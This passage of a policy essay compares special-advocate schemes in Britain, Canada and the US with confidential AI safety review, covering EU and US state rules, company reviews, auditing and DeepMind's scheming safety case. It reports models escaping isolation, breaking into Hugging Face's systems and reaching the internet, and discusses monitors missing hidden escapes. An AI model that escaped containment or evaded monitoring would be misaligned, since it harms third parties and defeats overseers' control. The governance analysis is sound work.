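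In 2011, a litigant argued before the Supreme Court that the office was too close to the government's lawyers. Lord Mance rejected the argument, partly because an advocate or court that suspected the two were not properly separated would raise the problem at once. That is roughly what happened here, since Toney objected the next day and had her papers back within weeks. But Tim Buley, who acted alongside Toney, told the court that advocates who do the job effectively might now fear a referral or even prosecution.

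Chamberlain also ruled that an advocate who wants to use secret papers from one case in another needs permission from the court or from whoever supplied the papers. He would certainly have given Toney permission, but the rule makes it harder for advocates to build up the kind of knowledge that a government department accumulates routinely.

### Poor support or a flawed role?

McCullough's case depends on the failures having been avoidable. The record partly confirms this, because support improved when officials made an effort. But the failures lasted a long time. Ministers told Parliament in 2012 that a database was nearly ready, and in 2024 they were promising to build one. Carelessness alone is hard to accept as the explanation. The government pays for people whose job is to make its own cases harder to win, and the person harmed by poor support may never find out.

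Toney's case also suggests that more money would not be enough, because a better-funded support office would still belong to the department that represents the other side. Moving the office elsewhere could fix that, so the failure is avoidable.

A harsher reading is that special advocates make an unfair procedure look fair. If so, better support for them might do harm by making the procedure look fairer. Some of the terrorism suspects the government detained after 2001 refused to deal with the advocates. The ministers who appointed the advocates were also the chief legal advisers to the ministers who had ordered the detention. The government responded by letting excluded people choose from a list. McCullough came close to the harsher view when he wrote that advocates could not be "complicit in operating a system" with known and uncorrected flaws, but he objected to the flaws, not the role.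 Ouseley could not settle the matter because his terms of reference barred him from considering whether closed procedures should exist.

The worry has some basis in the court rules. At a contested hearing under the 2013 Act, the government cannot rely on secret evidence unless the Attorney General has appointed a special advocate. An advocate who accepts an appointment therefore makes the closed hearing less unfair, but also makes it possible. Six weeks before the May 2024 response, most of the advocates told the government that they could not in good conscience take on new cases. In his foreword to the response, the Lord Chancellor, Alex Chalk, wrote that the procedure kept fair and open justice "properly balanced" with national security.

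Special advocates do get results for excluded people, including in recent cases. In the High Court's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), the judge credited the "diligence and careful work" of two special advocates for an agreement that turned some of the secret material into gists, or summaries, that could be disclosed openly.

Excluded people also often ask for an advocate. According to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *The Ruling on the Participation of a Special Advocate in Statutory Inquiries* (2025), most of the survivors and families taking part wanted special advocates in its closed hearings. The inquiry could hold those hearings without advocates, so their request would not have made the secrecy possible. The chair refused in November 2025, and a court challenge described in Irish Legal News' *NI High Court* does not appear to have changed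 this. But people can prefer an advocate to nobody and still think the hearing unfair.

An advocate's presence proves little. Chamberlain draws the same lesson from the early detention cases, and adds that advocates must be independent of the government and be seen to be. But the harsher reading, that advocates are decoration, goes too far as a general account. The refusal itself is evidence against it, because advocates who can withdraw publicly can also remove the reassurance their presence gives, as John Cline did on a smaller scale when he left the FISA panel. Special advocates could do this fairly safely because they are barristers with other work, but a regulator's own employee would find it much harder.

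### Who bore the cost

The advocates' leverage came from a rule under which the government could not have used secret evidence in new civil cases if all of them had refused. It might then have gone back to settling claims it wanted to fight. In practice the threat was much weaker, because existing cases continued, some advocates still took new ones, and the Attorney General could appoint newcomers. The clearest gain was the 2025 rule changes, which the government might have made anyway.

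The refusal left people with new cases fewer experienced advocates to choose from, and taint checks could rule out some of those who remained. McCullough acknowledged this drawback and called the decision difficult. A newcomer with little training and no database would probably do the job less well, so for some people the refusal may have worsened the problem it was meant to solve.

Delay also tends to hurt the excluded person more than the government. A cancelled passport stays cancelled until the court rules. A claimant such as the Campaign Against Arms Trade, which needed the secret evidence to win, may have no case without an advocate. In an AI licensing review, the developer would be waiting for the decision, so a refusal by challengers would put pressure on both the company and the regulator. The regulator might go ahead without them, unless the law made a challenger's appointment a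 condition of relying on confidential evidence, as the UK court rules do.

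## Canada and the US Data Protection Review Court: two variants of the special advocate

In Britain, special advocates generally cannot talk to the excluded person once they have read the secret evidence. Until 2002, a Canadian review committee let its lawyers keep questioning people facing deportation after the lawyers had read the secret file. In the US, a FISA Court judge can often proceed without an amicus, but the newer Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance, must have a special advocate in every case.

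### The review committee's lawyers

Canada's Parliament set up the Security Intelligence Review Committee (SIRC) in 1984 to monitor the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The committee also examined cases in which ministers wanted to deport a permanent resident on security grounds. It could summon witnesses and read almost everything CSIS held, apart from cabinet papers.

The person and their own lawyers normally attended the hearing. The presiding committee member sent them out before a witness gave secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer working for the committee cross-examined the witness in their place. That lawyer then negotiated a summary of the evidence with CSIS. The person came back, received the summary and could ask questions based on it.

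The committee's lawyers could also meet the person after reading the secret file. *A Bismarckian Moment* (Forcese and Waldman, 2008) reports that the lawyers asked indirect questions to avoid revealing what they knew. If CSIS alleged a meeting on a certain evening, for instance, a lawyer might ask about the person's movements over the whole month. One of the committee's outside lawyers said that some cases had depended on what people told them in this way. Another, Gordon Cameron, told a Senate committee in 2008 that continued access to the person was sometimes the only way to hear the other side of the story.

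The committee also had someone sit in on these conversations. Waldman told Parliament that this person's presence protected the lawyer against a later accusation of leaking, and that the person could warn the lawyer about a risky question (openparliament.ca).

Waldman had been on the other side of similar contact when he represented Maher Arar, a Canadian whom the United States had sent to Syria, where he was tortured. At a public inquiry into what Canadian officials had done, the inquiry's lawyers read all the secret evidence and then kept meeting Arar's team. The team often wondered why the lawyers were asking a particular question and never found out. Paul Cavalluzzo, the inquiry's lead counsel, told them afterwards that their answers had been extremely important for his cross-examination of the secret witnesses.

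Waldman said there were no leaks from the Arar inquiry, and he and Forcese heard of no government complaint about a leak by the committee's lawyers. This evidence is useful, but most of it comes from lawyers who used the practice or wanted to extend it, and a leak that nobody noticed would not have led to a complaint.

The committee's lawyers served both the committee and the excluded person, and its in-house lawyers had to appear impartial. When a case needed especially aggressive cross-examination, the committee might hire an outside lawyer, but the Department of Justice had to approve each one. In 2006 the department refused to let the committee make these appointments itself. Forcese told Parliament that he saw no reason why a lawyer who also served the committee would be less likely to disclose secrets by accident than an independent advocate, so he thought an independent advocate could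 have the same access.

### The Supreme Court's use of the committee in Charkaoui

Parliament gradually took deportation cases away from the committee. Ministers could bypass it for foreign nationals from 1988 and for permanent residents from 2002. Instead, two ministers signed a security certificate declaring that the person could not stay in Canada, and a Federal Court judge decided whether the certificate was reasonable. The judge could rely on secret evidence after hearing only the government. James Hugessen, a judge of the court, complained publicly in 2002 that the procedure made judges "a little bit like a fig leaf".

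Three men with certificates against them, Adil Charkaoui, Hassan Almrei and Mohamed Harkat, challenged this procedure. In February 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held in *Charkaoui v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2007) that the procedure was unconstitutional. A judge can notice contradictions between documents but sees only what the ministers choose to file, and the person who could correct mistakes doesn't know what the judge needs to hear. The court held that the government must either give the person the necessary information or find "a substantial substitute" for it.

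The government could still have saved the procedure by showing that it limited the person's rights as little as reasonably possible. This was very hard to argue because Canada had already used a fairer method, the committee's, in the same kind of case. Nobody told the court that the committee's lawyers had worked badly or explained why the new law had dropped them. The court also cited the British special advocates, while noting criticism of the limits on their contact and resources. It gave Parliament a year to choose a remedy.

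The judgment describes the committee's hearings in some detail but does not mention that the committee's lawyers could question the person after reading the file. Parliament could therefore comply with the judgment without restoring that contact. In *Chahal*, the European judges had praised a Canadian procedure, probably the committee's, but Britain's version of it limited contact much more strictly. Canada then adopted something close to the British version.

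### The scheme Parliament chose

The new scheme took effect in February 2008 as an amendment to the Government of Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001). The judge must appoint a special advocate in every certificate case. If the person named in the certificate asks for a particular advocate, the judge must appoint that advocate unless this would cause unreasonable delay, a conflict of interest or a risk that the advocate might reveal secrets learned elsewhere. In Britain, officials assess that last risk and give no reasons.

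The advocate can dispute the government's claim that evidence must stay secret, argue that the evidence is irrelevant or unreliable, and cross-examine witnesses in the closed hearing. The judge can also authorise any other power the advocate needs to protect the person. But after receiving the secret evidence, the advocate needs the judge's permission to discuss the case with anyone, including other advocates.

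A judge reviewing an ordinary immigration decision has no duty to appoint an advocate when the government asks to withhold evidence. In 2015 Parliament also allowed judges to excuse ministers from giving the advocate relevant material that they had not filed as evidence, if it would not help the person concerned understand the case.

Before Parliament acted, Forcese and Waldman's *Seeking Justice in an Unfair Process* (2007) argued that a special advocate would need full disclosure and meaningful contact with the affected person after seeing the secret evidence. Without these, the advocate would be no better than an experienced judge sitting alone, and could make an unfair hearing look fair. This may overstate the problem. The first cases under the new scheme produced results that the old procedure had not, although the advocates needed some help from the courts.

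### What changed in the certificate cases

Much of that help came in 2008, from a second Supreme Court ruling on Charkaoui. *Charkaoui II and the Value of Disclosure*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, explains that the ruling required CSIS to keep all its information relevant to a named person and give it to the judge and the special advocates. The advocates could then look for material that the government had not relied on.

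In May 2009, Charkaoui's advocates asked the Federal Court to order ministers to ask foreign agencies for permission to publish information the agencies had supplied. The government later withdrew key evidence to keep it confidential, much as British ministers had done in the control-order cases. In October, Justice Danièle Tremblay-Lamer quashed the certificate because the remaining evidence could not support it.

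The result was clearer for Almrei than for Charkaoui, whose certificate failed after the government removed part of its own case. Ministers signed a new certificate against Almrei on the day the scheme took effect. Justice Richard Mosley examined the evidence, rejected the government's case and quashed the certificate in December 2009. Global News' *Court quashes security certificate against Almrei* quotes his finding that Almrei "has not engaged in terrorism".

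The legal scholar Rayner Thwaites credits the procedural changes after 2007 with the release of two of the five certified men by the end of 2009. The effect of the advocates' work is hard to separate from that of the new duty of disclosure, since each made the other more useful.

Harkat's advocates had less success. In January 2009 Justice Simon Noël let them consult the advocates in other certificate cases, something the FISA Court's amici also need permission to do. But he refused to let them learn the identities of CSIS informants and question them. He also refused to make ministers ask foreign agencies for newer information about Harkat's alleged associates. CSIS had destroyed the original recordings and notes of intercepted conversations, leaving only summaries. Noël accepted the summaries and upheld the certificate.

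An appeal court later excluded the summaries of conversations Harkat had not taken part in, and told Noël to reconsider the case without them. In 2014 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and restored the certificate. It agreed with the advocates that CSIS informants have no automatic legal privilege, but this did not change the result for Harkat.

The Department of Justice Canada's *Special Advocates Program Evaluation* counted nearly 13,000 hours of work by special advocates on six cases between 2010 and early 2015, including 4,686 on the case of a man named Mahjoub. The advocates generally had no junior lawyers or clerks who could handle the secret papers, so they did their own photocopying. The law requires the Minister of Justice to give them adequate support, but the judge in Mahjoub's case found that they had not received it and ordered the minister to report on when the technical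 problems would be fixed.

Participants in the evaluation mostly thought the advocates provided a real challenge. But the lawyers for the named people could not judge this themselves because the work was secret. They told the evaluators they had little choice but to trust the advocates.

### What Harkat decided about fairness and contact

Harkat also argued that the scheme itself was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014) but called it "an imperfect substitute for full disclosure in an open court". The judge must monitor fairness throughout and can stop the case if the process becomes unfair.

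The court set a minimum for disclosure similar to the British rule in *AF (No 3)* but stricter in one respect, because the person must know the essence of the evidence as well as the allegations. If the government cannot disclose that much safely, it must withdraw the evidence, even if this ends the case. Judges must also be sceptical of secrecy claims, and ministers must prove that disclosure would cause harm, not merely that it could.

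Harkat argued that an advocate who needs a judge's permission to speak to the person cannot protect them properly. The court disagreed, noting that the person can send the advocate as many messages as they like and that the judge can allow the advocate to reply. It told judges to take "a liberal approach" and refuse permission only if the minister shows that a real risk of harmful disclosure is more likely than not. The court also said that advocates should, as far as possible, be able to investigate by talking to the person, the person's lawyers and anyone else with useful information.

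Harkat also worried that an advocate might have to reveal confidential discussions or tactics to get permission. British advocates have this problem when the government reads their proposed messages. The Supreme Court noted that a Canadian advocate can ask to make the request without the ministers' lawyers present. It left open what should happen if an advocate could not make the request without revealing a privileged conversation, because this had not happened in Harkat's case.

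On paper, this is much closer to the old committee's practice than the British rule is, but it is less clear how much actually changed. In the 2015 evaluation, advocates and the named people's lawyers still called the limits on contact their most pressing concern. But most of the work they described came before the 2014 ruling, and by then there were few active cases in which judges could apply the liberal approach.

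### A special advocate in every case

In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no independent tribunal to hear their complaints about American surveillance. In response, President Biden created a new complaints system by executive order in October 2022, and the Attorney General set up the Data Protection Review Court by regulation. The court is part of the executive branch rather than the federal judiciary, but its judges come from outside the government.

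Someone in the EU who suspects that American intelligence agencies have misused their data first complains to their national data protection authority. They do not have to show that an agency collected their data, which they could rarely prove. The authority passes the complaint to the United States, where the civil liberties officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates. Either the complainant or an intelligence agency can then ask the court to review the officer's decision.

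Three judges hear each case. They must select a special advocate from a list of cleared lawyers the Attorney General has appointed, even if the case is not novel or difficult. The advocate argues for the complainant's interests and makes sure the judges understand the facts and the law, but is not the complainant's lawyer. The advocate can read the classified record of the officer's investigation, which the complainant never sees.

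The advocate can also send the complainant written questions after reading the record, once officials have checked that they contain nothing secret. This allows more contact than a complete ban, but the kind of exploratory conversation that Cavalluzzo had with Arar's lawyers would be difficult. The questions cannot reveal whether the agencies hold any of the complainant's data, so the complainant may not know which facts would help.

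At the end, every complainant receives essentially the same message, that the review either found no violation or led to an order to correct one. If the answer were more informative, a foreign spy could file a complaint to find out whether the Americans were watching. But the uniform message also means that someone whose complaint succeeded cannot tell that it did, or judge whether the advocate helped.

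### The Latombe judgment

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the European Commission's 2023 decision that the new arrangement protected Europeans' data adequately. He argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent because the American executive had created it. The General Court rejected his case in September 2025, citing the rules for appointing the judges, the limits on removing them, and the ban on the Attorney General and intelligence agencies interfering with their work. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice that October.

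The General Court assessed the arrangement as it stood in 2023, before the review court had any record to examine. Its judgment therefore supports the design but is not evidence that the advocates are effective. In its first review of the arrangement, in 2024, the Commission reported that no complaints had yet come in. It is unclear whether the review court has decided any cases since. Even if it has, its work would be hard to assess because its decisions are secret.

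### Automatic appointment and contact after access

Automatic appointment means that a judge who has heard only the government does not have to decide whether its case is weak enough to need an opponent. Canada's certificate cases are the better evidence that this can be useful, because an advocate took part each time and two certificates failed within two years. The American court shows that the rule guarantees little by itself. Having an advocate in every case does not help people who never complain, and most targets of secret surveillance have no reason to think they should.

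The evidence on contact is less complete but fairly clearly favors allowing some. Canadian lawyers who could question people after reading the secret file thought it helped them find explanations that the file did not contain, and there is no known leak from the practice. This does not prove that contact is safe, especially with less experienced lawyers or a more dangerous secret, but it makes a near-total ban harder to defend when a judge could instead approve contact case by case, or a witness could sit in the room.

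## How confidential AI safety review works now, and who tests developers' claims

No regulator in the European Union, California or New York has to approve an advanced AI model before its developer releases it. The developer writes its own account of the risks, sends some of it to an official body and publishes an edited version. Outside experts test some of the claims, but neither the European rules nor the two state laws provide for a cleared challenger to argue against the developer. It is unclear whether any licensing bill now before a legislature would create that role.

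The table compares these rules with OpenAI's internal process and a proposal for federal law that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026.

| Regime | What the developer submits, and to whom | What stays secret | Who can contest it | Can anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A safety framework and a report on each model, to the European Commission's AI Office | The full report | Outside evaluators, through their results; a panel of independent experts, through alerts | Not before release, but the Commission can act afterwards |
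| California's SB 53 | A framework and release reports, to the public; summaries of risks from internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The summaries, and whatever the developer redacts | The Attorney General, by suing; employees, by reporting dangers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same documents, with incident reports to a new state office | Whatever the developer redacts | The Attorney General, by suing | No |
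| OpenAI's internal review | Test results and evidence about safeguards, to the company's own reviewers | Most of it | Internal advisers and invited outside assessors | Yes, the company's leaders |
| Amodei's outline | A risk assessment, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators | The sensitive details | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Yes, the government |

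### The European model reports

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

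A developer that follows the Code gives the AI Office a report on each model by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it has sent an interim version. In the report, which is close to a safety case, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Under the last requirement, developers in effect list defeaters for their own argument, but they can list only the ones they have thought of and have little reason to search hard for the worst.

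The developer must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is understandable because so few qualified people are available, but it lets a developer that finds no evaluators release the model on schedule without independent testing.

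The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, is probably the nearest thing to a challenger in these rules. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", and it can ask the Commission to obtain documents from the developer. But its members must be impartial, and the rules do not require them to examine each report or look for the best argument against it. A company that builds products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office about a breach, though it would not normally have seen the confidential report.

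Because the AI Office may receive the report on launch day, any objection is likely to come too late to affect the release. The Commission can still ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A challenger under these rules would therefore be arguing for a recall, which is harder to win than a delay once millions of people are using a model.

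### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new model. In the report, they must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to use any.

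A developer can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or security if it describes the kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. State officials do not routinely check whether the redactions were justified. The most sensitive documents summarize the risks of a company's internal use of its own models. Companies send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services about every three months, and they are exempt from public records requests. The office can read them but has no power to stop the use they describe. If a developer breaks the law, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

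OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies the Californian and European rules. The risk assessments it describes cover models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting round human oversight. A challenger who could contest only these assessments would see little of what happens while a model is still in training.

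The weak point of this kind of law is that the company writes the standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that new legislation increasingly treats companies' safety frameworks as a way for outsiders to hold them to account, so it scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria to assess what each commits the company to do. California lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company set most of the thresholds. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own promises, but has much less basis for action if the promises were too weak.

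New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have ruled on whether a model's risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law and appear to have removed the ban. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, against California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That office can make rules, so it might later ask for more evidence than the act does, but the act does not give it the power to grant or refuse licences.

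### OpenAI's internal reviews

AI companies already make some of the decisions that a licensing authority would make. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and feedback. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

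OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes three stages for a model: research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade security limits and replays records of real programming work to see how it behaves. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, reexamines any alerts from the staff stage and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It then publishes a summary of the results.

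The company can stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, but the people who decide run the company that wants the release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisers work for the applicant, like the Justice Department staff who checked the FBI's searches, though they may be very good and certainly know more about the model than any outsider.

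AI models can also be dangerous before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A licence covering only public releases would not have applied to it, and a challenger who started work only when a licence application arrived would have missed it too.

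OpenAI has since given more outsiders access through a pilot, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November. The research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce took part. They evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring, and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, a dispute procedure and conflict-of-interest rules. As described, this access is better than any amicus has had to the FBI's files.

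OpenAI still sets the terms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company has published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors, including time for the company to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible when a finding would show attackers a way in, but it would be a problem in a licence review if it also kept the finding from the regulator until after the decision.

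### Amodei's outline

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes giving the decision to the government. The outline has five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in some detail:

- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
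- Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
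- Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This goes further than Anthropic's June proposal, which concerned deployment, and would cover models like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary and secretive judgements. Developers need that protection, but an arbitrary approval could equally harm the public, and Stanton's account includes no matching safeguard against one. The FISA Court's rules on appeals have the same imbalance.

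The waiting period could allow time for a challenge if it were long enough, though that is not its purpose. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. Two weeks is probably enough for a set of prepared tests, but very little time for an outsider to read a safety case, ask for missing records and have someone run new experiments.

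It is unclear how much of the outline could become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act on AI, but a political scientist told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such rules. In September, the President and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies now ask for somewhat more than this. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before deployment.

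### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Amodei (2026) had already acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this campaign, that Anthropic's support for regulation drew this accusation.

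The suspicion is reasonable. A company that already employs hundreds of safety staff can afford tests and embedded evaluators more easily than a rival that is catching up, and limiting the pace of progress tends to protect whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine and objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. Amodei seems to agree on that point. He wrote in November that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

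The outline applies only to frontier companies, so it would not burden most start-ups. A rule can also be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it. The more practical worry is that regulators who rely on developers to explain the technology, and licensed testers who rely on developers for income or access, may come to see the evidence as the developers do, even if no one acts improperly.

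That is an argument for a challenger, whose assignment doesn't change when everyone else is satisfied. But a challenger can also be captured. Someone who hopes to work for a developer next year, or needs its cooperation on another project, has a reason to raise only polite objections, and in a confidential review the public would not find out.

### Independent auditing

The main alternative to a challenger is an independent auditor, and work on auditing is much further advanced. The simplest version is the compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if the company followed it perfectly.

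The review options vary widely in strength. In the "minimalist" one, a large accounting firm reads organisation charts and published policies, and the company announces that a review took place. In the "comprehensive" one, an accounting firm and subject experts examine procedures, staff practices and technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both would let a company claim that outsiders had reviewed it, which is a reason to ask what a given review involved.

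Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because research in other fields suggests that employees work more carefully when they expect an audit. Staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their managers, although some may censor themselves when a reviewer is present. Other risks include cost, inaccurate findings and leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure does not measure how often reviewers leak secrets, but it helps explain why developers are reluctant to open their files to any auditor or challenger.

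Brundage and colleagues propose more ambitious audits that would examine the whole company, including models it never releases. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of having to accept the developer's, interview staff, and read records of how the company made its safety decisions. They would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true, since a small change to a model can make a recent audit misleading.

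The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the result. At the lowest level, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Current audits reach only this level, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At the next level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines more of the organisation. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at either of the top two levels, so an AI regulator cannot get that degree of certainty.

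Companies might still shop for a lenient auditor, especially if they pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a separate body to audit the auditors. They also want to let companies correct factual errors before an audit is final. This gives companies a say in the result, but nobody has a matching right to tell the auditor that a draft is too generous.

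### The same claim before an auditor and a challenger

An incident at OpenAI shows how the two roles differ. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now stops such work automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it has its strongest models keep trying to break out.

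Suppose OpenAI told a licensing authority that its monitoring would promptly stop any model that reached the internet. An auditor would check that the automatic stop covered every training job, compare the logs with the company's account and perhaps stage an escape to time the response. If everything worked, the authority could rely on the auditor's report. A challenger cannot give that kind of positive assurance, because if they find nothing wrong, the authority may not know whether the claim is sound or the challenger ran out of time.

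The challenger would start by pointing out that the September record concerns an escape that the monitor noticed. A missed escape would have produced no alert, so a file full of prompt alerts does not show how many escapes the monitor missed. The challenger might then ask the authority to order a test in which a separate team tries to hide its traffic from the monitor, and argue that the claim should be rejected or narrowed until the company has completed the test.

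### Whether a competent auditor makes a challenger redundant

A good auditor would probably think of that test too. Auditors are supposed to be sceptical, and the ones Brundage and colleagues describe would have more access, technical staff and time than any amicus or special advocate has had. An authority with its own experts could question the company directly, and embedded evaluators could tell the authority what the company's documents leave out. On this view, a challenger adds delay and very little information. The errors in the Carter Page applications were found through access to the FBI's records, not through argument.

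The shortage of experts strengthens this argument. Staff from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, also co-wrote the auditing proposal. The field is small enough that a cleared challenger would often come from the same few groups that supply the auditors, and arguing about safety cases would take experts away from testing models.

The argument is stronger on facts than on judgement. An auditor measures a company against a standard, and for advanced AI the standards are new, disputed and partly written by the companies. If the tasks in a biological-weapons test are too narrow, a company can still run the test perfectly and pass the audit. An adequacy review considers that problem, which a compliance review excludes by design. But its author must still reach an overall conclusion, and may give a doubt that seems 10% likely to be right only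 a sentence in an appendix. The challenger's job is to develop that doubt far enough for the authority to decide whether a 10% chance is acceptable.

The FISA Court's experience gives this reply some support, since even its able legal advisers do not contest the government's arguments as an opponent would. But AI auditors might behave differently, because they would have powers to investigate that the legal advisers lack. A technical reviewer can also sometimes settle a question by running an experiment, which is rarely possible with a point of law.

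Once an auditor has approved a safety claim, the developer will also cite the approval in support of its application, and a busy official is likely to give it a lot of weight. Someone needs to ask how much of the system the auditor saw, whether the conclusion still applies to the final model and what the company changed after reading the draft. The authority's staff could do this if they had the time and inclination. Assigning it to a challenger makes it more likely to happen, and costs less than a second audit because the challenger can start from the auditor's evidence.

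An audit is useful without a challenger, but a challenger without an audit, or equivalent access to the developer's records and models, would have to argue from a file the developer had assembled. An authority that can afford only one should therefore probably choose the auditor. The case for adding a challenger is strongest when the authority has the power to refuse approval and its decision depends on a contested inference from the tests, as it will for many of the most capable models.

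## Two outside reviews of AI safety arguments: Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In April 2026, six reviewers published a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while appearing compliant. Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has been reviewing the reports Anthropic writes on the risks of its own models. These reviews are probably the closest anyone has come to doing a cleared challenger's work on AI. But the companies cooperated voluntarily, and neither group argued before a regulator.

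The DeepMind reviewers saw almost no confidential material when they tried to defeat the company's argument. METR saw a great deal, but it aimed for a balanced verdict, as an auditor would.

### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's safety case, published in 2025, covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument has three steps:

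- To cause severe harm covertly, a model would need stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning some grasp of its own circumstances, such as who is monitoring it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Because the harm requires both abilities, DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. It doesn't have to prove that the model has good aims, which would be harder. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the argument and its tests, and for admitting some of the weak points.

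### How the reviewers worked

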